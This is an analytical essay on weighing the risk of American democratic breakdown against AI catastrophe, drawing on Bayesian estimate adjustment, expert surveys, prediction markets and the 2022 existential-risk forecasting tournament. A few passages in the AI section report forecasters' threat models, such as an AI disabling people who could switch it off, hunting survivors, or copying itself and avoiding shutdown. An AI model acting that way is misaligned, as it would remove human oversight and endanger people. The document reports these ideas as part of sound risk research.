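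### Adjusting an unreliable estimate

In a 2011 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that people are often wrong to take the expected value of a donation straight from a formula filled with guesses. He proposed combining the result with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate, and giving the estimate less weight the less reliable it is.

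If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the rule is exact. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the estimate be *x*, with an error whose standard deviation is *e*. The best combined figure is

(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

This average weights each number by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation cuts the weight to a quarter.

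Suppose that projects do no good on average, and that their true values have a standard deviation of 10 units. Here *m* = 0 and *s* = 10, and the results for four invented estimates are as follows:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Share of weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
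| 10 | 100 | 1% | 0.1 |

The firm estimate of 10 easily beats the noisy estimate of 1,000. If the error grows as fast as the claim, a tenfold larger claim ends up worth about a tenth as much, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. But the last row matters if the firm estimate represents work on democracy. Few people can say what a million dollars spent on protecting elections achieves, and with an error of 100, the estimate of 10 also shrinks to 0.1. The adjustment then gives no reason to prefer work on democracy to work on AI.

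With more independent evidence, a large estimate needs less downward adjustment. A hundred independent estimates that average 1,000, each with an error of 1,000, would together have an error of 100, and the adjusted value would be 9.9. In a follow-up post, GiveWell recommends looking at a charity from several angles for a similar reason. But a hundred AI forecasters who have read the same arguments are not independent, and averaging their answers would not remove any mistake they share.

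The adjustment also protects against a bias that arises when comparing many projects. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that a person who always picks the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. For example, if ten projects all achieve nothing and each estimate has a standard error of 100, the highest estimate will average about 154.

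Assuming a normal distribution matters most for the largest values. On the prior above, a project truly worth 1,000 would lie 100 standard deviations from the mean, so a huge success is practically impossible even before anyone looks at the evidence.

Suppose instead that the values of projects differ by multiples, so that their logarithms follow the bell curve. The typical project is worth 1 unit, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the estimate of 1,000 could also be off by a factor of ten, applying the formula to the logarithms gives a median of about 32. The expected value is higher, at about 119, because a few projects would be worth far more. A firm estimate of 10 would stay at about 10, so the noisy estimate now ranks higher, even though the adjustment has cut it by nearly nine-tenths.

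*On Priors* warns that such a model needs a good prior, and for AI catastrophe nobody agrees on one. Experience with ordinary charities suggests that claims of enormous benefit are usually wrong. A longtermist can reply that most charities never try to prevent extinction, and that preventing it would obviously be worth far more than what those charities achieve. Karnofsky's method shows why a donor shouldn't take either side's raw estimate literally, but it can't settle the disagreement about the prior. Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A friend gives Pascal similar advice, telling him to allow for mistakes in his own calculations, and Russell considers how far this would protect him from later muggers.

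### Losses with no agreed exchange rate

Better probability estimates would not help if the losses have no common measure. In an invented example, a 10% chance that democratic breakdown takes political freedom from 100 million people for 20 years is an expected loss of 200 million years of political freedom. A 0.1% chance that an AI catastrophe kills 800 million people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, or 32 million years of life if each person would have lived another 40 years. Someone who thinks a year without political freedom is as bad as losing a fifth of a year of life will rank breakdown as worse, while someone who says a tenth will rank AI catastrophe as worse. Many people would find either fraction arbitrary. Counting unborn generations requires another exchange rate, which is even harder to agree on.

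Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a broader criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems. They argue that longtermism looks neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but that its method favours whatever is easy to count. It can multiply a small probability by trillions of future lives, but it tends to leave out dignity and justice because they have no obvious number. They point to moral views on which a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. On such a view, a government may not jail journalists without trial even if doing so would slightly reduce the danger from AI.

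Loi and colleagues also claim that these abstractions draw attention and money away from present harms. They describe a route to catastrophe in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity can no longer deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals, but think longtermists neglect it because the chain is longer and harder to model. They concede that showing such a bias would take further research. They also cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms.

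Part of this criticism applies to how people use expected harm, not to the method itself. A longtermist can count harm to democracy as a risk factor, and anyone can give political freedom a large weight. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point as Shulman and Thornley, that people need not be longtermists to worry about the largest risks from AI. Rights do not settle the ranking, since an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also violate everyone's rights. But the objection based on rights does rule out some policies that an expected-harm calculation might recommend, such as giving up fair elections for a small gain in safety.

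### Dividing money among worldviews

A funder that can't compare causes on a single scale might divide its money among them. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) proposed this for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Under the proposal, a funder supports the best work according to each plausible worldview instead of giving everything to its favourite. A worldview here is a set of beliefs about values and how to do good, such as how much animals matter compared with people.

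The case for dividing money between the two causes is strongest when each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, suggested that ten times as much money in one area might do only twice as much good. Suppose this holds for both AI safety and democracy, and a funder plans to spend $100 million on AI safety. Moving $10 million of it to democracy would reduce the good done on AI by about 3%, and would do half as much good for democracy as the whole $100 million could. That looks worthwhile even to someone who can't say how the two kinds of good compare.

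A donor with $1,000 can't use this argument, because a gift that small won't exhaust the best opportunities in either field. Coefficient Giving also acknowledges the more basic objection that a funder who knew which worldview was right should put all its money behind it, just as an investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that share.

A funder who divides a budget among worldviews still needs probabilities to decide how much each should get. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, considered both the credence each worldview deserves, which is a probability, and the "total value at stake" if it is right. If the share also rises with the value at stake, a worldview that includes trillions of future lives could receive nearly the whole budget, which is what the division was meant to prevent. Democracy might also get nothing if some other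 cause ranks higher under each worldview on the funder's list.

### Choosing what works under many assumptions

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They recommend protecting a free press and other foundations of democracy, making AI developers more open about their systems, and protecting whistleblowers, all of which they expect to help whatever happens with AI. Their 2026 essay adds practical defences, such as finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. They are more cautious about the open release of powerful models, which would keep control of AI from falling into a few hands but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

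Such advice suits a legislature whose members disagree about AI. But a list of safe choices doesn't say how much to spend on each, and different rules for choosing without probabilities can give different answers. In this invented example, higher numbers mean more good:

| Use of the money | AI stays easy to control | AI becomes hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and a free press | 10 | 1 |
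| Research on controlling AI | 0 | 20 |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | 8 | 8 |

Someone who wants the best worst case will choose audits and whistleblower protection, which always do at least 8 units of good. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose research, which falls at most 10 units short of the best choice, while audits could fall 12 short and courts and the press 19. Someone who wants the most expected good will choose audits only if the chance that AI becomes hard to control is between about 22% and 40%. Courts and the press do better below that range, and research does better above it.

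Someone also has to decide which possibilities go into the table. If they leave out the right-hand column as too far-fetched, funding courts and the press looks best in every remaining case.

### Minimum protections for each risk

The remaining approach sets a minimum level of protection against each risk before anyone compares what is left. A government might rule that no AI emergency can justify suspending elections or the courts, and that no company may release its most powerful systems until outside auditors have tested them. It could then spend the rest of its budget however it liked. This fits the view of Loi and colleagues that some rights cannot be traded away, and it prevents a small change in an estimate from removing all protection against either risk.

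The minimum still depends on judgements about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, and no legislature demands a minimum defence against one, presumably because its members think it very unlikely. Anyone who wants a minimum for AI must think an AI catastrophe is more likely than that. The two minimums may also conflict. If a government could stop a dangerous AI project in time only by ignoring the courts, it could not meet both. To choose between them, it would have to judge how likely the danger was and how much the loss of legal limits on its power would matter.

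## How likely democratic breakdown is

Estimates of the chance that the United States will stop being a democracy run from close to zero to about one in three, and much of that range comes from different definitions of breakdown. Judging by history, the risk for a rich, old democracy is very low. In July 2026, American political scientists gave, on average, an 8% chance that voters will be unable to remove the country's leaders in 2032, and a further 27% chance of a milder system with unfair elections and weak checks on power. All of these estimates predate the November 2026 midterms, in which the president's party lost both houses of Congress and the president accepted the result.

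### What past breakdowns imply

In 1996, the political scientist Adam Przeworski and three co-authors used data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 to estimate how long a democracy would last, on average, at each level of income. The last column below shows the ten-year risk of breakdown implied by their estimates, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Expected life of a democracy | Chance of breakdown within ten years |
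|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.5 years | 71% |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 16 years | 48% |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 33 years | 26% |
| $4,000 to $6,000 | 100 years | 10% |

They found no breakdowns in democracies with incomes above $6,055 per person, Argentina's level shortly before its 1976 coup. That is roughly $18,000 in today's prices, and the average American income is several times higher. In 2005, Przeworski counted 35 democracies that had spent a combined total of about 1,000 years above that level, and none had failed.

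Some risk of breakdown is possible even though the record contains none. If the risk were 0.3% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no breakdown in 1,000 years. A risk much above 0.3% a year, or 3% a decade, is therefore unlikely to have produced this record. But most of those years come from Western countries after the Second World War, which shared allies and an economic boom. The years therefore amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tests, and the upper limit on the risk should be higher.

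The finding also depends on what counts as a breakdown. V-Dem eventually classified Turkey and Hungary as electoral autocracies at higher incomes than Argentina's, so by its measure fairly rich democracies do fail. However, Hungarian voters removed their government in 2026, which suggests that Hungary had not broken down in the stricter sense.

In 2023, the political scientist Daniel Treisman used historical data to estimate the danger to today's democracies. He found that the recent rate of breakdown was not unusual and that the affected countries' economic characteristics explained it well. He estimated that the risk for the United States was extremely low. He based that estimate on a comparison with other rich democracies, and he made it before Trump's second term, when the events that worry people most took place.

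### Whether the United States is an exception

Kurt Weyland chose a more worrying comparison group, countries with populist governments. Of 40 such governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020, he found that seven led to authoritarian rule, or about 18%. Weyland argues that populists can impose authoritarian rule only when institutions are weak and something unusual gives them overwhelming support, such as solving a severe crisis or receiving an oil windfall. He thinks the United States lacks these conditions, so its risk should be well below 18%. Its constitution, for example, is very hard to amend. A commenter on Lintz's post called this a major difference from Hungary, where Viktor Orbán could change the constitution in his first year.

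Levitsky and Way think the US constitution has already failed to protect democracy. *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (McFaul 2026) quotes their judgment, from the month before the midterms, that the country had "crossed the line into competitive authoritarianism", a system in which the opposition competes at an unfair disadvantage. A president can create that disadvantage without a new constitution, because prosecutors and regulators already answer to him. If that is right, a constitution that is hard to amend protects a country less than Weyland supposes.

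A special issue of *Political Science Quarterly* set out much the same disagreement. Its co-editor Robert Shapiro discussed it with Willard (2026) the day after the midterms, in *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* One camp points to Trump's attempts to influence election results. The other, the "democratic realists", accepts that his actions are unprecedented but expects the political system to contain them, mainly because the constitution leaves the states to run elections. Shapiro thought this decentralization had worked as a safeguard.

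Both camps could be right about different outcomes. Because the states run elections, it is hard to cancel or falsify a national vote, but this does little to stop a president from investigating opponents or pressuring universities. Weyland's reasoning therefore gives more reason to expect that voters will still be able to remove a government than that the opposition will be able to compete on fair terms.

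### What expert ratings measure

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth College and other universities, has surveyed political science faculty at American colleges since 2017, asking them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), its latest published survey, reports an average rating of 60 from 568 experts who answered between 10 and 27 July. This was the highest average of Trump's second term. The average had been 67 in November 2024 and fell to its lowest point, 53, in April 2025.

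A rating of 60 describes how democratic the country is now, and does not mean it has a 40% chance of breakdown. The best way to interpret it is to compare it with other ratings. Experts recently gave Canada 88, Britain 83, Poland 63 and Mexico 60. They also gave 93 to a hypothetical strong democracy, with independent courts and equal media access for all parties, and 47 to a hypothetical "illiberal democracy", where the executive influences the courts and opposition campaigns face disadvantages. The United States is closer to the second description, but a country can stay at 60 for decades without breaking down.

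The July survey also asked directly about the type of regime, now and in 2032. This comes much closer to an estimate of breakdown.

| Description | Experts who say it fits now | Average probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 41% | 27% |
| Leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks | 1% | 8% |

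The 8% figure best fits the strict definition of democratic breakdown. Adding the 27% gives 35% for a broader definition. But 41% of the experts thought the country already had tilted elections and weak checks. For them, the 27% describes a failure to recover, so the 35% is not simply the chance that American democracy will break down in the future. The figures also describe the country only in 2032, so they would miss a breakdown that ended before then.

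V-Dem's ratings also measure the present, but only once a year. The American score on its liberal democracy index fell by 24% in 2025, taking the country from 20th to 51st of 179, according to Particle News' *V-Dem 2026 report finds unprecedented US democratic decline under Trump* (2026). Bright Line Watch's more frequent surveys suggest that nearly all of the decline came in the first months of that year, and that ratings then levelled off. An annual figure can't show this, so a reader who saw only V-Dem's score might expect another fall of the same size in 2026.

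The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* (2026) reports that six of the ten countries V-Dem newly identified as moving towards autocracy, including Italy, are in Europe and North America. Rich democracies may now be less safe than they were in the decades Przeworski studied, although most countries that backslide stop short of autocracy or recover from it.

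### The experts' politics

Democrats outnumber Republicans by about 8.5 to 1 among the political scientists Bright Line Watch surveys. When Metaculus (2025) announced a forecasting project with the group and called it nonpartisan, a commenter objected that the group was basically a set of left-wing academics, some of whom had worked for Democrats. The commenter also complained that the project's questions left out anything that might embarrass the previous administration. One question is whether the Justice Department overrode normal procedures to protect the president's family. The project had scored it "no" for the Biden years, but the commenter thought the lenient plea deal offered to Biden's son should have counted.

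Metaculus agreed to reconsider the label, but replied that Bright Line Watch had also criticised the Biden administration harshly, and that in Trump's first term its experts had rated democracy higher than the public did. The July 2026 figures give some support to this defence. Among the public, Democrats rated American democracy at 50 and Republicans at 59, so the experts' rating of 60 was closer to the Republican view. 81% of the experts thought elections were free of pervasive fraud and manipulation, compared with 62% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans.

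The experts' predictions for 2032 depend heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028. On average, they expect a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. The small gap between the first two suggests that Trump worries them far more than his party does. A critic could answer that dislike of Trump is itself a political bias. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether they are biased, because there is no true score to check them against.

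Bright Line Watch has found that its experts tend to predict more bad events than happen, so it now publishes a corrected version of some of their forecasts. It did not correct the 8% and 27% forecasts for 2032. If the same pessimism affects them, both are too high.

### The Metaculus index

Metaculus, a site where people make forecasts without betting money, launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index with Bright Line Watch in December 2025. Forecasters estimate the probability that each of 39 specific events will happen within a two-year period, and the index is the average of those probabilities. The events concern matters such as elections, civil liberties and the rule of law.

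The index stood at 39.7 in March 2026, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the expected value for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%. The essay suggests that the trouble-free off-year elections of November 2025 may have reassured forecasters.

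An average of 39.7 means that forecasters expect about 40% of the listed events to happen, not that they see a 40% chance of breakdown, because many of the events are compatible with free elections. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events then counted for 2025–26 had already happened. One was counted because a former vice admiral ran for the House of Representatives less than six months after leaving active duty. That may weaken the norm that the military stays out of politics, but it isn't democratic breakdown. Since an event that has happened counts as 100%, those 11 would keep the average for 2025–26 above 29% even if the forecasts for the other 26 fell to zero.

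The index can also hide a large change in the most serious danger. Suppose an index averages the answers to ten questions, nine about lesser abuses at 40% each and one about cancelling elections at 1%. If the chance of cancelled elections rises to 20%, the average rises only from 36.1% to 38%.

Forecasts of specific events are more informative. In August 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance that the president would pardon at least ten people affiliated with him in 2027–28, and 85% that the White House would direct agencies to target three or more prominent critics. They gave a 45% chance that an official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while AI forecasting systems and the corrected expert forecasts gave 11% to 24%. All of these groups gave only a 4% to 11% chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court.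 Forecasters therefore expected many abuses of power to continue, but they thought the suspension of habeas corpus, one of the steps that would make opposition dangerous, was much less likely.

Comparisons with earlier presidencies are less reliable. Metaculus calculated the index for 2021–24 by checking which of the events had happened in those years, but the questions were written in 2025, when some kinds of misconduct were especially prominent. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* gives the example of a question about favours for firms that buy a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a form of influence that had so far involved only Republicans. Questions written in 2021 might have described different misconduct.

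### Market prices and other forecasts

The table gives nine forecasts that people often quote, from Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket (where traders bet real money). Lintz recorded the October values at the time. The March post gives different October values for four of the forecasts, shown in brackets.

| Question | Site | 8 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* stops classing the US as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
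| Trump keeps executive power past 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| Civil war before 2031 | Metaculus | 4% (3%) | 3% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 3% | 2% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 15% | 18% |
| Trump attempts to run again in 2028 or 2032 | Manifold | 25% (23%) | 20% |
| The US is still a liberal democracy at the end of his term (V-Dem) | Manifold | 61% (69%) | 40% |
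| "The end of democracy as we know it" | Manifold | 48% (26%) | 23% |
| Civil war before 2030 | Manifold | 13% | 8% |

The largest disagreement is over the market on "the end of democracy as we know it". A commenter on the March post recalled that it was in the 40s in October, which supports Lintz's figure. If the commenter is right, traders became much less worried over the winter, and the March post left out most of that change.

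The *Economist* question has the clearest test. The magazine's research arm scores countries from 0 to 10 and no longer counts them as democracies at 6 or below. Metaculus' *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025) put the expected American score for 2026 at 7.37, well above that cutoff. On Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States*, traders gave an 18% chance in October 2025 that the country would lose its classification as a democracy, compared with 25% on Metaculus. The seven-point gap is a reasonable indication of how imprecise any one of these forecasts is.

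### Whether markets can price democratic decline

The March post argues that prediction markets are structurally unable to price slow democratic decline. Its main reason is the cost of tying up money, which the former Manifold trader had also raised. A "no" share pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. If a trader thinks the chance of the event is *q*, the interest rate is *r* and the market closes in *n* years, the most the trader should pay for a "no" share is

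(1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*)ⁿ

and the most the trader should pay for a "yes" share is *q*/(1 + *r*)ⁿ. Between those limits, a savings account is a better investment than correcting the price.

The market price of an unlikely event can be far above its true probability, but only slightly below it. With a 4% interest rate and four years until the market closes, a "yes" price anywhere from about 2.6% to 17% would give no one a reason to trade, even if everyone knew that the chance of breakdown was 3%. If the chance were 25%, the range would be about 21% to 36%.

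This works against the post's conclusion that markets understate the danger, because the post's argument implies that they overstate the probability of unlikely events. The post also cites research by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, who analysed more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. According to the post, they found that traders overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones, with a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in markets that had more than 100 days to run. If a similar bias affected Manifold's 23% for the end of democracy, the true probability would be between 12% and 18%.

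The cost of tying up money also has little to do with most of the nine forecasts. Three come from Metaculus, where nobody stakes any money, and five from Manifold, where the money has no use outside the site. Only the Polymarket price involves real money, and Polymarket had begun paying 4% interest on such positions in September 2025. (Play money isn't free of the problem, since a Manifold trader who ties it up for years can't use it on other questions.)

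The post compares the markets with the experts over different periods. The 14-point fall in expert ratings occurred between November 2024 and April 2025, ending six months before the market window opened. Over roughly the same months as the market comparison, the experts became slightly more positive. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) gives a rating of 54 for September 2025. Its *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) gives ratings from the next surveys of 60 in late December, 56 in January after American forces captured Venezuela's president, and 57 in February and March.

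The markets moved in the same direction as the experts, and neither moved much. The post's median movement of 3 points ignores direction, but if increases in worry count as positive, the median change is −1 point, whichever set of October values is used.

Long-range forecasts also change with events. The probability on Metaculus' question *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index*, which runs to 2040, rose from 30% in January 2025 to 50% by November.

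The post makes a better objection about how the questions are worded. A proposed change to the rules of the Manifold market on liberal democracy lowered its price by 18 points. The Metaculus question on civil war requires at least 500 combat deaths within six months, and only after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act, so a violent collapse might not count. These faults are a reason to read the rules before quoting a price, but they don't show that prices are usually too low.

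### What the midterms changed

Prominent Republicans did not deny the legitimacy of the results of the 3 November 2026 elections, although many people had expected the losers to reject them. Manifold's *If Democrats win the 2026 Midterms will Republicans contest or deny* stood at 82% in May, though only seven people had traded in it. Brendan Nyhan, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt (2026), in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, that experts had widely expected such denials.

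More specific forecasts did better. Metaculus forecasters gave a 17% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive Senate or governor's races would refuse to concede. The corrected expert forecast was 14%, and AI forecasters gave 26% to 42%. The specialists surveyed in *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (Rakich, 2026) thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn an election.

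The political scientist Frances Lee predicted in September that the elections would follow the normal pattern, and said afterwards that she had been too cautious. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), she noted that the president's party lost about as many seats as would be expected from his approval rating. New district maps meant to protect Republicans had backfired in places. In North Carolina, legislators had drawn a map for Republicans to win 11 of the 14 seats, but Democrats appeared likely to hold 10.

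How far this should lower an estimate of breakdown depends on how likely the same result would have been in a country heading for breakdown. Suppose someone had put the chance of breakdown at 20%, and expected an election whose losers accepted defeat with 90% probability if democracy was safe but only 30% if it was not. After such an election, the chance of breakdown falls to

(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 8%.

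But the margin was very large. *The Good Fight Club* (Mounk 2026) gave provisional projections of 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, up from 47, and 261 in the House. Nyhan thought the result was hard to deny because it was so clear. If even a president determined to stay in power would probably have accepted such a clear defeat, the 30% should be higher. Raising it to 60% lowers the chance of breakdown only to 14%. A presidential election decided by a few thousand votes would be a much harder test, and Lee said that the closest races, still undecided when she spoke, would test the losers more than the others had.

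Close observers disagree about what comes next. McFaul wrote that Trump's "autocratic project is now winding down", because a Democratic Congress would defeat further attempts. Levitsky expected Trump to keep trying, but with less success. The White House rejected the premise of such assessments and told Langfitt that Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections.

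## How likely AI catastrophe is

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so every estimate of the risk depends on judgement. In the largest forecasting tournament on existential risks, held in 2022, AI experts gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave about 2%. The median estimates for extinction were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups argued for months but did little to narrow the gap, and AI has since progressed faster than either expected.

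### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The superforecasters had earned that label on questions about things like foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than two years ahead. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or existential risk in general. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

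Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Everyone first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. Next, the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. People could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing, which produced more than five million words.

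The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of AI or a tyrant, which is one reason the tournament's figures are lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI.

Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the answer will not arrive until 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted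 the others best scored highest. The institute also offered prizes for good written arguments. People who do well at reciprocal scoring tend to make accurate short-range forecasts too, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a post by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the pathogen figures come from Williams. The nuclear figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the totals from its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

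| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the first four rows are specialists in that row's subject. There were about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons, but only seven for pathogens, so one or two people could have changed the pathogen medians considerably. The institute asked the pathogen questions in a separate survey and kept them out of the team discussions, in case people worked out something dangerous while debating them.

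Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Some participants doubted that anything could reduce humanity to 5,000 people. They argued, for instance, that an AI would gain little by tracking down the roughly two million people who live in the Sahara. Astral Codex Ten's essay *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants still gave AI the highest extinction risk because, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

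Even the lower extinction estimate, a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the 3% estimate amounts to 240 million. Perhaps for this reason, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

Both groups expected most of the danger to come later in the century:

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
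|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The time horizon matters when comparing AI with democratic breakdown, because most political forecasts end around 2030. The political scientists gave an 8% chance that American voters will be unable to remove their leaders in 2032. That is more than twenty times the AI experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2030, but lower than their figure for 2100. The AI forecasts are also four years older than the political ones. Participants last changed them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

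### Why neither side persuaded the other

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had changed the other's views much after four months of discussion, despite prizes for persuasion. Both groups put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other dangers outside human control at about 0.004%, which doesn't fit the idea that experts simply give high numbers for everything. The groups disagreed about events that have never happened, rather than about dangers like these, for which there are data.

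Experts and superforecasters also largely agreed that AI would become very capable. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected one in 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. They disagreed more about how AI would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

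A survey after the tournament separated the two questions by asking people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap.

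The written arguments show where the rest came from. People with low estimates thought that governments would regulate AI, that nobody would give it control of critical systems, and that humans would fight back. People with high estimates answered that handing over control would be too efficient to resist, that an AI might disable anyone who could switch it off, and that it would only need to succeed once. Past experience can't settle this disagreement because both sides are predicting how institutions will behave in a situation they have never faced.

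Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was just the latest round of hype. Others, commenting on the institute's announcement, complained that they argued in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. They said replies could take more than a week, and one of them had forgotten the subject by then.

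About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter who quoted the full report. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The 12% is therefore the median of about 30 people who were willing to spend a summer debating existential risk, and other AI researchers might have answered differently.

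People who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is a good reason to prefer low estimates only if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the distant future well. The superforecasters' scores are weak evidence of that, because they scored well mainly by predicting each other, and members of their small community had discussed forecasts together for years.

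### A debate between the most and least worried

To find out whether better discussion would help, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI debate it in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the method, in which the two sides try to identify what they disagree about. According to Karger, the concerned side put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical side put it at 0.1%.

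Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, so lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Karger thought that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, yet they barely changed their estimates.

The two sides also disagreed little about the next few years. The organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. The best of these was expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the two sides' estimates by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, would conclude that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect the answer to change their estimate much. The concerned side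 said their estimate would also depend heavily on whether great powers went to war.

The two sides were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned side gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned side 40%. Very bad outcomes included extinction, and a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing.

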